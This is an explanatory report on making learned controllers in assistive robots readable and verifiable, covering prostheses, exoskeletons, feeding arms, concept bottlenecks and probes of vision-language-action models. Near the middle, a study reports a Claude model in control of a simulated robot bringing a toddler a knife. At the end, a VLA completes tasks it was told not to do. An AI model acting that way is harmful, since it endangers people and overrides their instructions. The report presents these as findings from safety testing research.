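# Interpretability and modular verification of learned internal representations in assistive robots

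## What does a learned assistive robot compute inside, and why check it?

An assistive robot helps a person with movement or with daily tasks such as eating, dressing and fetching things, often in physical contact with the person's body. For decades engineers wrote the control rules by hand, but they increasingly train neural networks to do the same work. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. A trained network can move a leg or a spoon well, but the values it computes between sensor and motor have no labels to show what they represent, such as the distance to the person's mouth. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these values represent. Formal verification researchers try to prove that the robot follows a stated rule in every situation in a stated set.

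### Four kinds of assistive robot

A powered prosthesis replaces a missing limb and has motors at its joints. An exoskeleton is a powered frame worn around a person's own limb, with motors that assist the muscles. Some exoskeleton controllers estimate the moment, or turning force, that those muscles produce at a joint.

Feeding and dressing arms do what a caregiver's arm would otherwise do. According to *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), the first feeding devices date from the 1970s and 1980s, and only two of the well-known ones, Neater Eater and Obi, are still sold. Neither is widely used. Many of these devices struggled to pick up food or spilled it on the way to the mouth.

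Mobile home robots are the newest kind. In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) imagine one that prepares breakfast, feeds its user at the table and later helps with grooming beside a wheelchair. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) report in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that humanoid home robots are still prototypes.

### One control cycle, from sensor to movement

The prosthesis shows most clearly where the networks are now used. In the older design, a high-level program infers the user's activity, or mode, such as walking on the level or climbing stairs. A mid-level program looks up how stiff and how damped each joint should be in that mode and computes a torque, and a low-level program drives the motors. *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this design. Tuning can take trained clinicians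 up to five hours per user, and each error in recognising the mode can unbalance the user. People with a lower-limb amputation take 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day, so a program that recognises the mode correctly 99% of the time still gets 30 to 40 steps a day wrong.

Shim and colleagues replaced the upper two levels with neural networks that run on a small computer at the knee. The cycle repeats 100 times a second. It begins with 28 sensor readings: the angle and speed of the knee and ankle, six forces and moments from a load cell in the leg, and eighteen readings from three motion sensors. The computer keeps the last 1.87 seconds of each channel, so the network receives 28 × 187 = 5,236 numbers. While the foot carries weight, the network outputs a torque for each joint. While the leg swings freely, a second network predicts the joint positions for the next 300 milliseconds. The motor controller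 carries out the command, with some hand-written damping added for safety. The user shifts their weight in response to the leg's movement, and the sensors measure the result for the next cycle.

Inside such a network, each unit does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies its inputs x₁ … xₙ by learned weights, adds them up with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple bending function σ, which may for instance turn negative values into zero:

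h = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result h is the unit's activation. Units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. Shim and colleagues' networks have 64 filters in each layer, so at any instant a layer holds 64 activations. Training set the weights to reduce the error at the output, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of these activations. A compact list of internal numbers like this is called a latent vector, and the set of values it can take is called a latent space.

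The policy, π, is the whole function from sensor readings to action. If oₜ is what the robot senses at step t, its action is uₜ = π(oₜ). The action then changes the world according to sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ, pₜ), where s is the physical state of robot and user, and p is whatever the person does. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, and it can turn small errors into large ones. When Shim and colleagues fed their network sensor recordings from a walk under the older controller, its ankle torque matched that controller's with an R² of 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement). When the same network drove the leg, R² fell to 0.80 for ankle torque and from 0.97 to 0.68 for ankle angle, because each slight deviation altered the next input and the deviations built up.

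Robot arms and home robots often use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" and outputs arm movements. A general-purpose language model can supervise the VLA. Speed is one reason to divide the work this way. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

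General-purpose models have advanced quickly since then. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid, though no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its robot-control index, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA in November. The VLA worked with a second model to sort car parts at 96% success in a factory pilot, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials.

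### A feeding arm that must stop 5 cm from the mouth

A feeding arm on a wheelchair might pick up a piece of food with a fork, carry it towards the user's face, stop 5 cm from the mouth and hold still while the user leans in to take the bite. This arm and its 5 cm limit are invented, but the sequence follows real designs. According to *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022), most published systems stop outside the mouth and leave the last movement to the user.

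Suppose a camera on the arm feeds a network that turns each image into a latent vector of 256 numbers. A second, small network estimates the distance to the mouth in centimetres from that vector. The policy takes the same vector, together with the joint angles, and outputs joint speeds. The distance estimate is a readable variable because it has a unit and anyone can check it with a ruler. The 256 numbers are not readable in this way, since one of them may track whether the mouth is open, the lighting, or a mixture of both. The policy may rely on any of these numbers without using the distance estimate.

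A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. For the stopping rule, it must require the fork to stay at least 5 cm from the user's mouth until the arm has come to rest. A ban on shorter distances at any time would count every bite as a violation, since the user closes the gap. Wu and colleagues write rules of this kind as a function h(x) = dist(robot, human) − d_min, where x is the current state, and the state is safe as long as h(x) ≥ 0. For the feeding arm, d_min is 5 cm; in their example of a robot that cuts food with a knife, it is 10 cm.

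An arm that never leaves the plate would obey that rule without feeding the user. Engineers therefore pair a safety property (nothing bad ever happens) with a liveness property (something good eventually happens), here that the fork reaches a position from which the user can take the food. If the user's head jerks forward faster than the arm can brake, the distance will drop below 5 cm whatever the network computes, so any guarantee has to include an assumed maximum head speed. Delay also reduces the margin. When the gap is closing at 10 cm per second and the camera image is 0.3 seconds old, the fork is 3 cm closer than the software calculates.

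### Reading, proving and testing

An interpretability researcher asks whether the arm's latent vector contains the distance to the mouth and whether the policy uses it. Someone verifying the arm asks whether it stops in time for every head position, food item and lighting condition in a stated set. Either question can be answered without the other. Researchers might understand the network's internals and find that it brakes too late, or they might prove that it always brakes in time without learning what the vector's 256 numbers represent.

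For the prosthesis, Shim and colleagues used a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. It attributed about 72% of the rise in predicted ankle torque to one signal, the forward-and-back bending moment in the load cell. When they set that signal to zero in recorded data, the predicted peak torque fell by 76%. These results are good evidence about what drives the torque, but they don't establish an upper limit on the torque that some unusual combination of readings might produce.

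Testing records what the robot does in particular situations, while formal verification is a mathematical proof about a model of the system that covers every case the model allows. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes one classic technique, model checking, which explores all possible executions of a model and either confirms the specification or returns a sequence of events that breaks it. The paper distinguishes this from falsification, a deliberate search for such a sequence. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system meets its specification.

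A proof is also only as reliable as its description of the world. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, an overview of the field, notes that no specification covers the full behaviour of a physical system, and that proofs depend on assumptions and simplifications. People are the hardest part to describe because there is no model of a "typical" human, whereas two robots of the same type can share a model.

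### Why look inside at all

The clearest reason to check what an assistive robot computes is that the robot touches the user's body. A feeding arm works at the face, where *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) warns that excessive force can hurt or injure. The paper also notes that leaning forward for a bite can be tiring or impossible for people with severe limitations of the neck and upper body. Someone who cannot lean towards a fork often cannot pull away from one either, so they lack a safeguard that most machines used near people depend on. The wearer of a powered prosthetic leg is in a similar position because they cannot take the leg off mid-stride.

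These users are also the people a network is least likely to have trained on. Wu and colleagues observe that those who most need physical help are the least represented in robot datasets, and that most VLA training data comes from places with no people in them. Shim and colleagues saw how a learned controller can behave with an unfamiliar body, though only in one person. In their training data, which came from 18 people with above-knee amputations, peak ankle torque rose with walking speed, by 0.96 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight for each extra metre per second. Four people then walked with the controller, and for one of them, an able-bodied participant new to the device, torque fell with speed, by 0.47 in the same units. Shim and colleagues had already found the signal that the torque depended on, so they could suggest that this participant's unusual way of loading the leg caused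 the reversal.

The network did worse at the knee. Late in each step it produced a bending torque that the older controller did not, and agreement between the two was close to zero (R² of 0.00 on recordings and 0.04 in live walking). The fault appeared in both conditions, so feedback through the loop did not cause it. Shim and colleagues suspect that, because the training examples came from controllers tuned differently for each person, the network learned something close to an average that matched none of them. That is plausible, but they could not identify which part of the network was responsible. An engineer who cannot locate a fault has to retrain the network without knowing whether that will fix it.

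Users also have an interest in transparency. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a mealtime-assistance robot that people can adapt to their own needs. A preparatory study with 19 care recipients led the team to make transparency a design principle alongside adaptability and safety.

### The case for judging behaviour alone

One argument against checking the robot's internal representations is that a fork injures someone by where it goes and how hard it presses, and an observer can measure both from outside. If the arm stops at 5 cm every time, the person eating doesn't need to care what its 256 numbers mean, and a persuasive account of those numbers won't reassure them if the arm fails to stop there.

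Some specialists in formal methods support the argument. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* ranks techniques from most to least exhaustive, starting with automatic construction from a specification, followed by verification, monitoring during operation, and testing. The less exhaustive techniques can handle more realistic systems. Testing copes with the most complex ones, while the article calls it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system. It also says that tests give no formal guarantee and that no single technique is enough.

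The argument is right about the goal, since the 5 cm rule is itself a rule about outward behaviour. Its weakness is the number of trials it needs. Suppose every meal carries the same unknown probability p of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of n meals in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

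For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the arm fails in fewer than 1 meal in 100,000, the testers need about 300,000 meals without a failure. At three meals a day, that takes 274 years with one arm, or 2.7 years with a hundred arms. If one failure occurs during testing, they need about 474,000 meals.

The target is not excessive, because even 1 failure in 100,000 meals would mean about 110 failures a year among 10,000 users eating three meals a day. Everyday success rates fall far short of that level. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Real trials of feeding robots are also very small. Jenamani and colleagues fed two people three meals each in their homes to show that users could adapt the system to themselves, which is a serious undertaking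 in this field. If the trial were treated as a safety test, six flawless meals would still leave an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate.

Even 300,000 meals would be weaker evidence than the formula implies, because meals with the same user are not independent. If the arm fails only with a head posture that one user in a thousand has, a trial with 100 users has a 90% chance of including nobody with that posture, however many meals each user eats. Retraining the network also weakens the evidence from earlier meals, since the retrained network may fail where the old one did not.

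Trials are easier to run in simulation, and *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* uses it partly because experiments with real users raise ethical and safety problems. But the 3/n bound then applies only to the simulated mouth. The setting of a test can greatly affect its results. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on the same everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot, one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of a real-world rate, but a developer who had run only the written test would have missed the problem.

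A proof can cover a one-in-a-thousand head posture as well as the common ones without sampling, provided that the stated set includes that posture and the model of the arm, camera and user is accurate. To construct a proof, engineers need the network's weights and the arithmetic between its layers, which they cannot observe by watching the robot at the dinner table.

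## Which internal variables can be made readable by design?

An internal variable is easiest to read when engineers choose it before training. They pick a quantity that a laboratory can measure, train the network to estimate it, and let the rest of the controller use only that estimate. Exoskeletons are the clearest example because biomechanics laboratories already measured suitable quantities in standard units.

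### From gait phase to joint moment

Exoskeleton controllers have long relied on gait phase, a number that rises from 0 at one heel strike to 1 at the next strike of the same heel. A controller can use the phase to look up the torque for that point in the stride. Anyone can check the phase, because a pressure sensor in the shoe registers each heel strike. But phase is defined only for repeating movements, so it doesn't apply when a person gets up from a chair. Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation* that the median bout of walking lasts only four steps.

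Their controller instead uses the biological joint moment, which is the net moment from the wearer's own muscles, usually divided by body mass and given in newton-metres per kilogram (Nm/kg). This moment has a value at every instant of every movement, so the controller doesn't need to classify the activity as walking or lifting a box. No wearable sensor measures it directly. In a laboratory, cameras track markers on the body while plates in the floor measure the force under each foot. A method called inverse dynamics then uses these measurements to calculate the joint moments that produced the motion. Molinaro and colleagues used the laboratory values as labels to train the network to estimate joint moments from wearable sensors alone.

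### From sensor readings to motor torque

The exoskeleton has motors at the hips and knees and repeats its control cycle 55 times a second. It has motion sensors on the thighs, shins and feet, angle sensors at the four joints, and pressure-sensitive insoles. For each leg, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) takes the recent history of these signals. A TCN slides small learned filters along that history, and each successive layer covers a longer stretch of time. The network outputs the total moment at the hip and at the knee, which comes from both the muscles and the motor. The software subtracts the measured motor torque to get the biological moment.

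Everything after that is arithmetic that engineers wrote by hand. The software multiplies the hip moment by 0.20 and the knee moment by 0.15, settings that were comfortable in pilot trials and kept the motors from overheating. It delays the hip signal by 100 milliseconds and the knee signal by 50. The longer delay at the hip lets the motor do more of its pushing in the direction in which the joint is already moving. A filter then removes jitter, which adds another 25 milliseconds, and a final step cuts off any command above 15 Nm. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Kinematic Representation Enables Reusable Biological Joint Moment Estimation*, write the same sequence for their own hip exoskeleton as one formula:

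τ(t) = clip[ F( α · m · M̂(t − Δt) ), −τₘₐₓ, τₘₐₓ ]

Here M̂ is the estimated moment per kilogram, m the wearer's mass, α the gain, Δt the delay and F the filter. Clipping keeps the torque between the two limits.

The network can affect the motor only through M̂, whereas the feeding arm's policy could bypass its distance estimate. The activations inside the TCN still have no labels.

Molinaro and colleagues tested the controller on 28 activities, including running, squatting, tug of war and sudden sideways cuts. They trained the network on 19 of these with data from 15 people, and ten people then wore the device. The estimates matched the laboratory values with an average R² of 0.83, and the match was about as good on the nine activities left out of training. A method based on gait phase and standard activity profiles did worse, even when the researchers supplied it with the correct activity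 and phase. Three people then tried eight deliberately unusual movements, including burpees, and R² at the hip fell as low as 0.24 on one of them. The estimate comes with no warning when this happens, so unfamiliar gait has to be detected separately.

Assistance reduced the wearer's effort in all ten activities where the researchers measured effort, by 5.3% to 19.7% compared with wearing the device unpowered. Level walking took more energy with the device than without it, probably because the device adds about 7 kg. Every participant was able-bodied, and the average age in the test group was 21.8.

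### Why an average error is not a limit

Suppose the wearer weighs 70 kg and the network estimates a hip moment of 0.8 Nm/kg. With an illustrative gain of 0.2, the motor adds

0.2 × 70 kg × 0.8 Nm/kg = 11.2 Nm

*Estimating human joint moments unifies exoskeleton control and reduces user effort* (Molinaro, Kang and Young, 2024) reports an average error of 0.142 Nm/kg for the earlier hip-only controller, tested in 35 walking conditions. The same multiplication converts this to about 2 Nm at the motor, so with this realistic error the torque would typically lie between about 9 and 13 Nm. An engineer can calculate this range because the variable has a unit, but could not work out anything about the feeding arm's movement from an error of 0.142 in one of its 256 latent numbers.

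The torque can be wrong by more than 2 Nm, because 0.142 Nm/kg is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. An estimate that is exactly right in 99 readings out of 100 and wrong by 1.42 Nm/kg in the remaining one has the same root-mean-square error, √(0.01 × 1.42²) = 0.142 Nm/kg. In the bad readings, the command is off by about 20 Nm before clipping. A filter would smooth away a single bad reading, but it would pass most of a continuous run of them, such as 0.6 seconds in every minute.

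The clip keeps the command within 15 Nm in either direction, whatever the network outputs, but the command may still have the wrong sign. If the correct command is +11.2 Nm and the network's error drives it to −15 Nm, the command is off by 26.2 Nm and the motor works against the leg.

Errors can also be largest where they matter most. In *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait*, Weigend, Choe and colleagues (2025) trained an ankle-moment estimator on data from four stroke survivors and tested it live with one. Over 159 strides, the root-mean-square error was 0.14 Nm/kg, but the estimate was off by an average of 0.24 Nm/kg at the peak of push-off. The timing was accurate to within 2% of a stride. They were not greatly concerned about the peak error because changing the gain can correct a consistent underestimate or overestimate.

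A weak ankle produces a small moment, so a controller that adds a fixed fraction of that moment gives the least help to the people who need the most. Better estimation wouldn't solve this problem. A readable variable at least makes the fault easy to see, because the formula shows a constant gain multiplying a moment that is too small.

### Joint angles as a shared interface

When a variable has a fixed meaning, engineers can change the hardware that supplies it. The 2024 network took signals from one set of sensors, so a device with different sensors would have needed new training data. Hwang and colleagues added another readable layer before the moment estimator. Each device converts its own sensor signals into joint angles and angular velocities, and the estimator receives only those. The team trained the estimator on public laboratory data from about 15 hours of walking by 51 people, then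 ran it unchanged on three sets of hardware.

| Hardware | Average error (Nm/kg) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Hip exoskeleton | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Knee exoskeleton | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Motion sensors worn on both legs | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The hip result is close to what earlier estimators achieved with data from their own device, but the knee result is clearly weaker. The error on the hip exoskeleton also rose from 0.12 to 0.25 Nm/kg as walking speed increased from 0.8 to 1.6 metres per second. The eight participants were healthy and walked steadily on flat ground or slopes, and both exoskeletons came from the same laboratory.

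Readable outputs let researchers check a network against measurements not used in its training. You and Zhou (2026), in *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations*, trained an exoskeleton network entirely in simulation, then fed it recorded joint angles from nine people and compared its torques with their measured joint moments. At the hip, the torque and moment curves had nearly the same shape, with a correlation of 0.94 at 1.8 metres per second. The match was worse at the knee, especially at high speeds and on steep slopes. Because the network outputs a relative value between −1 and 1, this comparison tests the shape and timing of the torque but not its size.

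Even with a good estimate, a controller needs a suitable rule for turning it into torque. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics*, kept the gain of a hip exoskeleton at 0.2 and varied the total delay from 40 to 320 milliseconds. The wearer's hip did less work at shorter delays, but energy use hardly depended on the delay. Averaged over the delays, assistance cut energy use by 9.75% on level ground and 7.20% uphill, compared with wearing the device unpowered. No delay gave a reliable benefit downhill, probably because the leg mostly brakes on the way down, while a scaled and delayed copy of the hip moment mostly propels. The team did not test this explanation directly. The estimates were fairly accurate downhill (R² of 0.86), so the problem was probably the fixed rule that turned them into torque.

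### Steering a seven-joint arm with a joystick

A robot arm may have no single quantity like the joint moment that captures what the user wants. An arm on a wheelchair can have seven joints, while its user may have only a joystick with two directions. Conventional controllers therefore have the user switch between modes. For example, the joystick moves a fork horizontally in one mode and tilts it in another. Cutting and picking up one piece of tofu can take four switches.

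Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, replaced the modes with a learned latent vector. The joystick position supplies two numbers, z, and a network called a decoder, φ, turns them into movements of all seven joints:

a = φ(z, c)

The context c includes the arm's current position, so the same push to the right can carry the fork towards the plate at first and turn it for cutting once it arrives. To train the decoder, the researchers guided the arm by hand through eating tasks. A second network, the encoder, compressed each recorded movement into two numbers, and the decoder had to rebuild the movement from them. Training minimised

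‖a − φ(z, c)‖² + λ · KL[ N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1) ]

The first term is the difference between the recorded movement a and the rebuilt one. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the encoder when its outputs, which have mean μ and spread σ, stray from a standard normal distribution. This penalty keeps the latent space orderly, so a slight tilt of the joystick is less likely to cause a wild movement.

The two latent numbers don't always have a meaning that anyone could name, such as "stab" or "cut". Losey and colleagues instead define how they should behave:

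- Controllability means that for any two states in the demonstrations, some sequence of latent actions takes the arm from one to the other.
- Consistency means that the same z has a similar effect in nearby states. If two starting states differ by less than δ, the states that follow differ by less than ε on a measure suited to the task, such as the position of the fork.
- Scaling means that a bigger push produces a bigger movement. Formally, the distance moved grows without limit as z grows.

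Training encourages these properties but does not guarantee them. The formal scaling condition is also weaker than the idea behind it, because it constrains only very large pushes and would allow a jump near the joystick's centre.

In four studies with non-disabled participants, latent actions generally made tasks faster. Eleven people prepared a mock apple pie with an arm that had learned from less than seven minutes of demonstrations. They finished sooner and used the joystick less than with conventional control, but showed no clear preference for either method. In a study of ten people, latent actions worked best when combined with shared autonomy, in which the arm blends the user's command with automatic movement towards a likely goal. Another ten people labelled a few sample movements with the joystick direction they would expect. A mapping fitted to each person's labels worked better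 than the unadjusted mapping. The fitting also used built-in assumptions, such as that opposite pushes should undo each other.

Two disabled men, aged 28 and 42, who had both used assistive arms for years, then operated the arm from home over a video link during the pandemic. The dessert task took each of them more than five minutes with a version of their usual controls and less than two with latent actions. Only the latent-action condition included shared autonomy, so it is unclear how much of the time saved came from the latent vector. One of the men "wasn't sure right off the bat what the joystick directions meant", but found the control intuitive after a minute or two.

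A user can therefore learn the two axes by trying them, and an engineer can test whether they behave consistently. But neither axis has a unit, so the engineer cannot do the kind of calculation that turned 0.142 Nm/kg into 2 Nm. If a task was missing from the demonstrations, the user has to go back to conventional control.

### Named concepts in the middle of a network

A concept bottleneck model makes its decision by way of a short list of named quantities. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes the model as a concept encoder g followed by a prediction head f:

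ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The input x might be a camera image, while ĉ is the set of estimated concepts and ŷ is the decision. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) gives the example of a bird classifier that first detects concepts such as "yellow legs" and "blue wings" and then predicts a barn swallow. In the usual method, the training data contain both the correct concepts and the correct answer, and training penalizes errors in either.

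For the feeding arm, the concepts could be the distance to the mouth, the speed of the head and whether the mouth is open, and f would turn these into a fork speed. If the fork advanced towards a closed mouth, an engineer could see whether g had misclassified the mouth or f had computed the wrong speed from correct concepts. The engineer could also change "closed" to "open" by hand and watch what the arm did. The exoskeleton controller already has this structure, with joint moments as its concepts and hand-written arithmetic as f. Most tests of concept bottlenecks use image classifiers, but a system called CW-Net has added named concepts to the planner of a self-driving car.

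### A world model checked on a pendulum

Concepts of this kind describe the present, but an arm that needs time to brake must also predict where the user's head will be. A world model makes such predictions in three steps: an encoder turns an observation into a latent vector z, a function dyn advances z by one time step, and a decoder turns the result into a predicted observation. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, call the model physically interpretable if a map v translates z into the physical state and

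v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)) for every z

where dyn_phys is the true physical law. In words, predicting first and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then applying physics.

Take a pendulum one metre long. Its physical state is its angle θ in radians and its angular velocity ω. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, with gravity at 9.8 m/s² and no friction, physics gives approximately

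θ′ = θ + 0.1ω, ω′ = ω − 0.98 sin θ

Suppose a network is trained on video of the pendulum and learns three latent numbers, where z₁ is ten times the angle, z₂ is ten times the velocity and z₃ is the brightness of the picture. The map v divides the first two by ten and drops the third. Suppose the network also learns the dynamics z₁′ = z₁ + 0.1z₂ and z₂′ = z₂ − 0.98z₁. If the pendulum starts from rest, the two sides of the condition are as follows.

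| Starting angle | Velocity after one step: predict, then translate | Velocity after one step: translate, then apply physics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 rad (6°) | −0.098 rad/s | −0.098 rad/s |
| 1.5 rad (86°) | −1.47 rad/s | −0.98 rad/s |

The model passes for small swings and fails for large ones because it has in effect replaced sin θ with θ. Yet z₁ gives the correct starting angle in both rows, so a latent number can be readable as a measurement of the present even when the model's predictions from it are 50% too high.

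A useless v can also satisfy the equation. If v mapped every latent vector to "hanging still", both sides would always agree, because a pendulum that hangs still stays still. The definition excludes this by requiring v(z) to be the actual state, which a tester has to confirm against measured angles. The network also needs at least two video frames, because one frame doesn't show which way the pendulum is swinging.

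Peper and colleagues tested their ideas on two standard simulations, a pole balanced on a cart and a lunar lander. Their models had 64 latent variables, and training tied only the first few to physical quantities. When they split the encoder into one part for the image and another for the physical state, predictions several steps ahead became more accurate. They measured prediction error, which is weaker evidence than checking the equation for every z.

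With a reliable v, an engineer could state the 5 cm rule in centimetres and apply it to a predicted state, whereas latent safety filters estimate danger directly from z. The robot arm's physics is well understood, so someone could check the condition for the arm's own movement, but nobody has an equation for how a particular person leans towards a fork.

### The cost in accuracy

A network that must compute its output from named variables may lose useful information. The MIT team got better accuracy than other concept bottlenecks by extracting concepts that an image classifier had already learned, but its lead author, Antonio De Santis, says that uninterpretable models still do better. Some designs recover the lost accuracy by letting unlabelled information bypass the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), such models can become much less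 accurate when the head must predict from the concepts alone.

Peper and colleagues found a similar drawback when they split their decoder into three smaller ones, each producing part of the image, to make verification easier. The split version had 28% fewer parameters for the cart and 78% fewer for the lander, but the image error rose from 0.029 to 0.052 for the cart and from 0.19 to 0.31 for the lander.

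In exoskeletons, joint moments gave better results than gait phase, so a better choice of readable variable can improve accuracy. But both variables are readable, and Molinaro and colleagues did not compare their controller with a network that outputs motor torque directly. Their results show that a controller built on a readable variable can help its wearer, but not whether an unrestricted network would help more. Restricting a controller to readable variables probably reduces performance only slightly when those variables contain nearly everything the task requires, as joint moments may for walking, and more when nobody can write a complete list of what the task requires.

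### Information that leaks through a named variable

Leakage is a more serious objection, because it can make a variable look readable when it is not. Suppose the feeding arm's head f would perform better with information about the room's brightness, but brightness is not one of the listed concepts. Training could then produce an encoder that outputs 6.00 cm in bright light and 6.01 cm in dim light for the same true distance. Anyone checking with a ruler would accept both values as correct, while f used the last digit as a measure of brightness.

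*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a case of this kind in which a classifier hid the name of a basketball team inside the concept "young". Leakage doesn't lower the model's accuracy, which makes it hard to notice. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The estimated concept Ĉ leaks if it reveals more about the answer Y than the true concept C does.

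*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage using shuffled concepts. A model that depends on the concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% for images in ten categories. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an older design leaked strongly because its head could extract class information from continuous concept values. However, a design can have a low leakage score even if its concepts don't explain its decisions. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from the concepts.

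One remedy is to pass on less detail. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a version that gives the head only yes-or-no concepts, though *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains even then. MIT's method allows only five concepts per prediction. Reducing a distance to yes or no would make it much less useful, but an engineer could round it to the nearest half centimetre, which would remove the light meter in the example above.

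The exoskeleton controller is better protected against leakage because its later stages are a fixed gain, a delay, a filter and a limit, none of which has learned to decode hidden information. Training also scored the network only on how well it matched the laboratory moment, so a hidden signal would not have improved its score. Leakage is a greater risk when developers train g and f together for task success, as they might for a feeding arm.

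### Pain and intent

All these methods need reference data to train or check against. Even laboratory values for joint moments are partly calculated. Weigend and colleagues warn that their labels were not fully accurate while the foot was off the ground, because inverse dynamics depends on assumptions about how mass is distributed in the leg.

Pain is much harder to make readable, since no instrument measures it and the best evidence is what the person reports. Even reports of comfort can diverge. In An and colleagues' study of delay, eight participants rated the assistance after each trial from one to five for comfort and benefit together. Their ratings varied widely, and they did not consistently favour any delay, although the sample was too small to rule out a shared preference. A network trained on the average of such ratings could output a number labelled "comfort" that was wrong for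 most of its users. Developers can still measure related quantities, such as the force of a spoon against the lips, but they should call that variable "lip force", since even a gentle touch can hurt a sore mouth.

Intent is also something that a robot has to infer. In the shared-autonomy system of Losey and colleagues, the arm starts with a list of possible goals and updates the probability b of each goal g after every joystick input u:

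b_new(g) ∝ P(u | s, g) · b(g)

Here, s is the current state, and P is the probability that a user with goal g would make that input. Suppose the list contains tofu and rice, each with a probability of 0.5, and the user makes a push that is four times as likely from someone who wants tofu as from someone who wants rice. The probability of tofu rises to 0.8, and after a second such push to 0.94. Even if the user was reaching for a napkin, which is not on the list, the arm still assigns tofu a probability of 0.94, because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1.

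An engineer can read that 0.94 and check the arithmetic behind it, but cannot tell from either that the user wants the napkin, which is not a listed goal. Losey and colleagues allow for changes of mind by rewarding latent actions that can still move the arm towards every listed goal, which helps a user who switches from tofu to rice. To handle the napkin, the system needs either an option for "none of these" or a joystick that can always override the automatic movement.

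## Can meaning be found inside a robot model after training?

Engineers have to build readable variables into a model before training starts, and most large robot models have none. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take much of their structure from language models, so researchers study them after training with methods borrowed from language-model research. Some methods only read the model's activations. Others change the activations and record how the robot's behavior changes, which is better evidence that the activations affect behavior. The VLA studies used robot arms that moved toys, blocks and groceries, mostly in simulation, and none of those arms assisted a person.

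A VLA divides its input into tokens, such as patches of an image and pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each one. Every layer adds its result to these lists, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Some VLAs have two parts. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a vision-language network processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert turns the result into the next 50 movements.

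### Reading a quantity with a probe

A linear probe predicts a known quantity y from the activations h:

ŷ = w · h + b

Researchers fit the probe's weights w and constant b to activations for which they know the right answer, leaving the network unchanged. Suppose the feeding arm's latent vector had only two numbers, h₁ = 0.1d + L and h₂ = L, where d is the distance to the mouth in centimetres and L is the brightness of the room. A probe with weights 10 and −10 recovers the distance exactly. At d = 5 and L = 0.3, the vector is (0.8, 0.3), and 10 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.3 = 5. But the probe would be just as accurate if the policy set the fork's speed from h₂ alone, in which case the distance would have no effect on the arm.

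Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five vision-language-action models (VLAs) and a small policy that takes no instructions, in more than 420,000 trials. In each VLA, a linear probe on the late layers identified the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. But when instructed not to do a task, π0.5, one of the five VLAs, still completed it in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 under the normal instruction.

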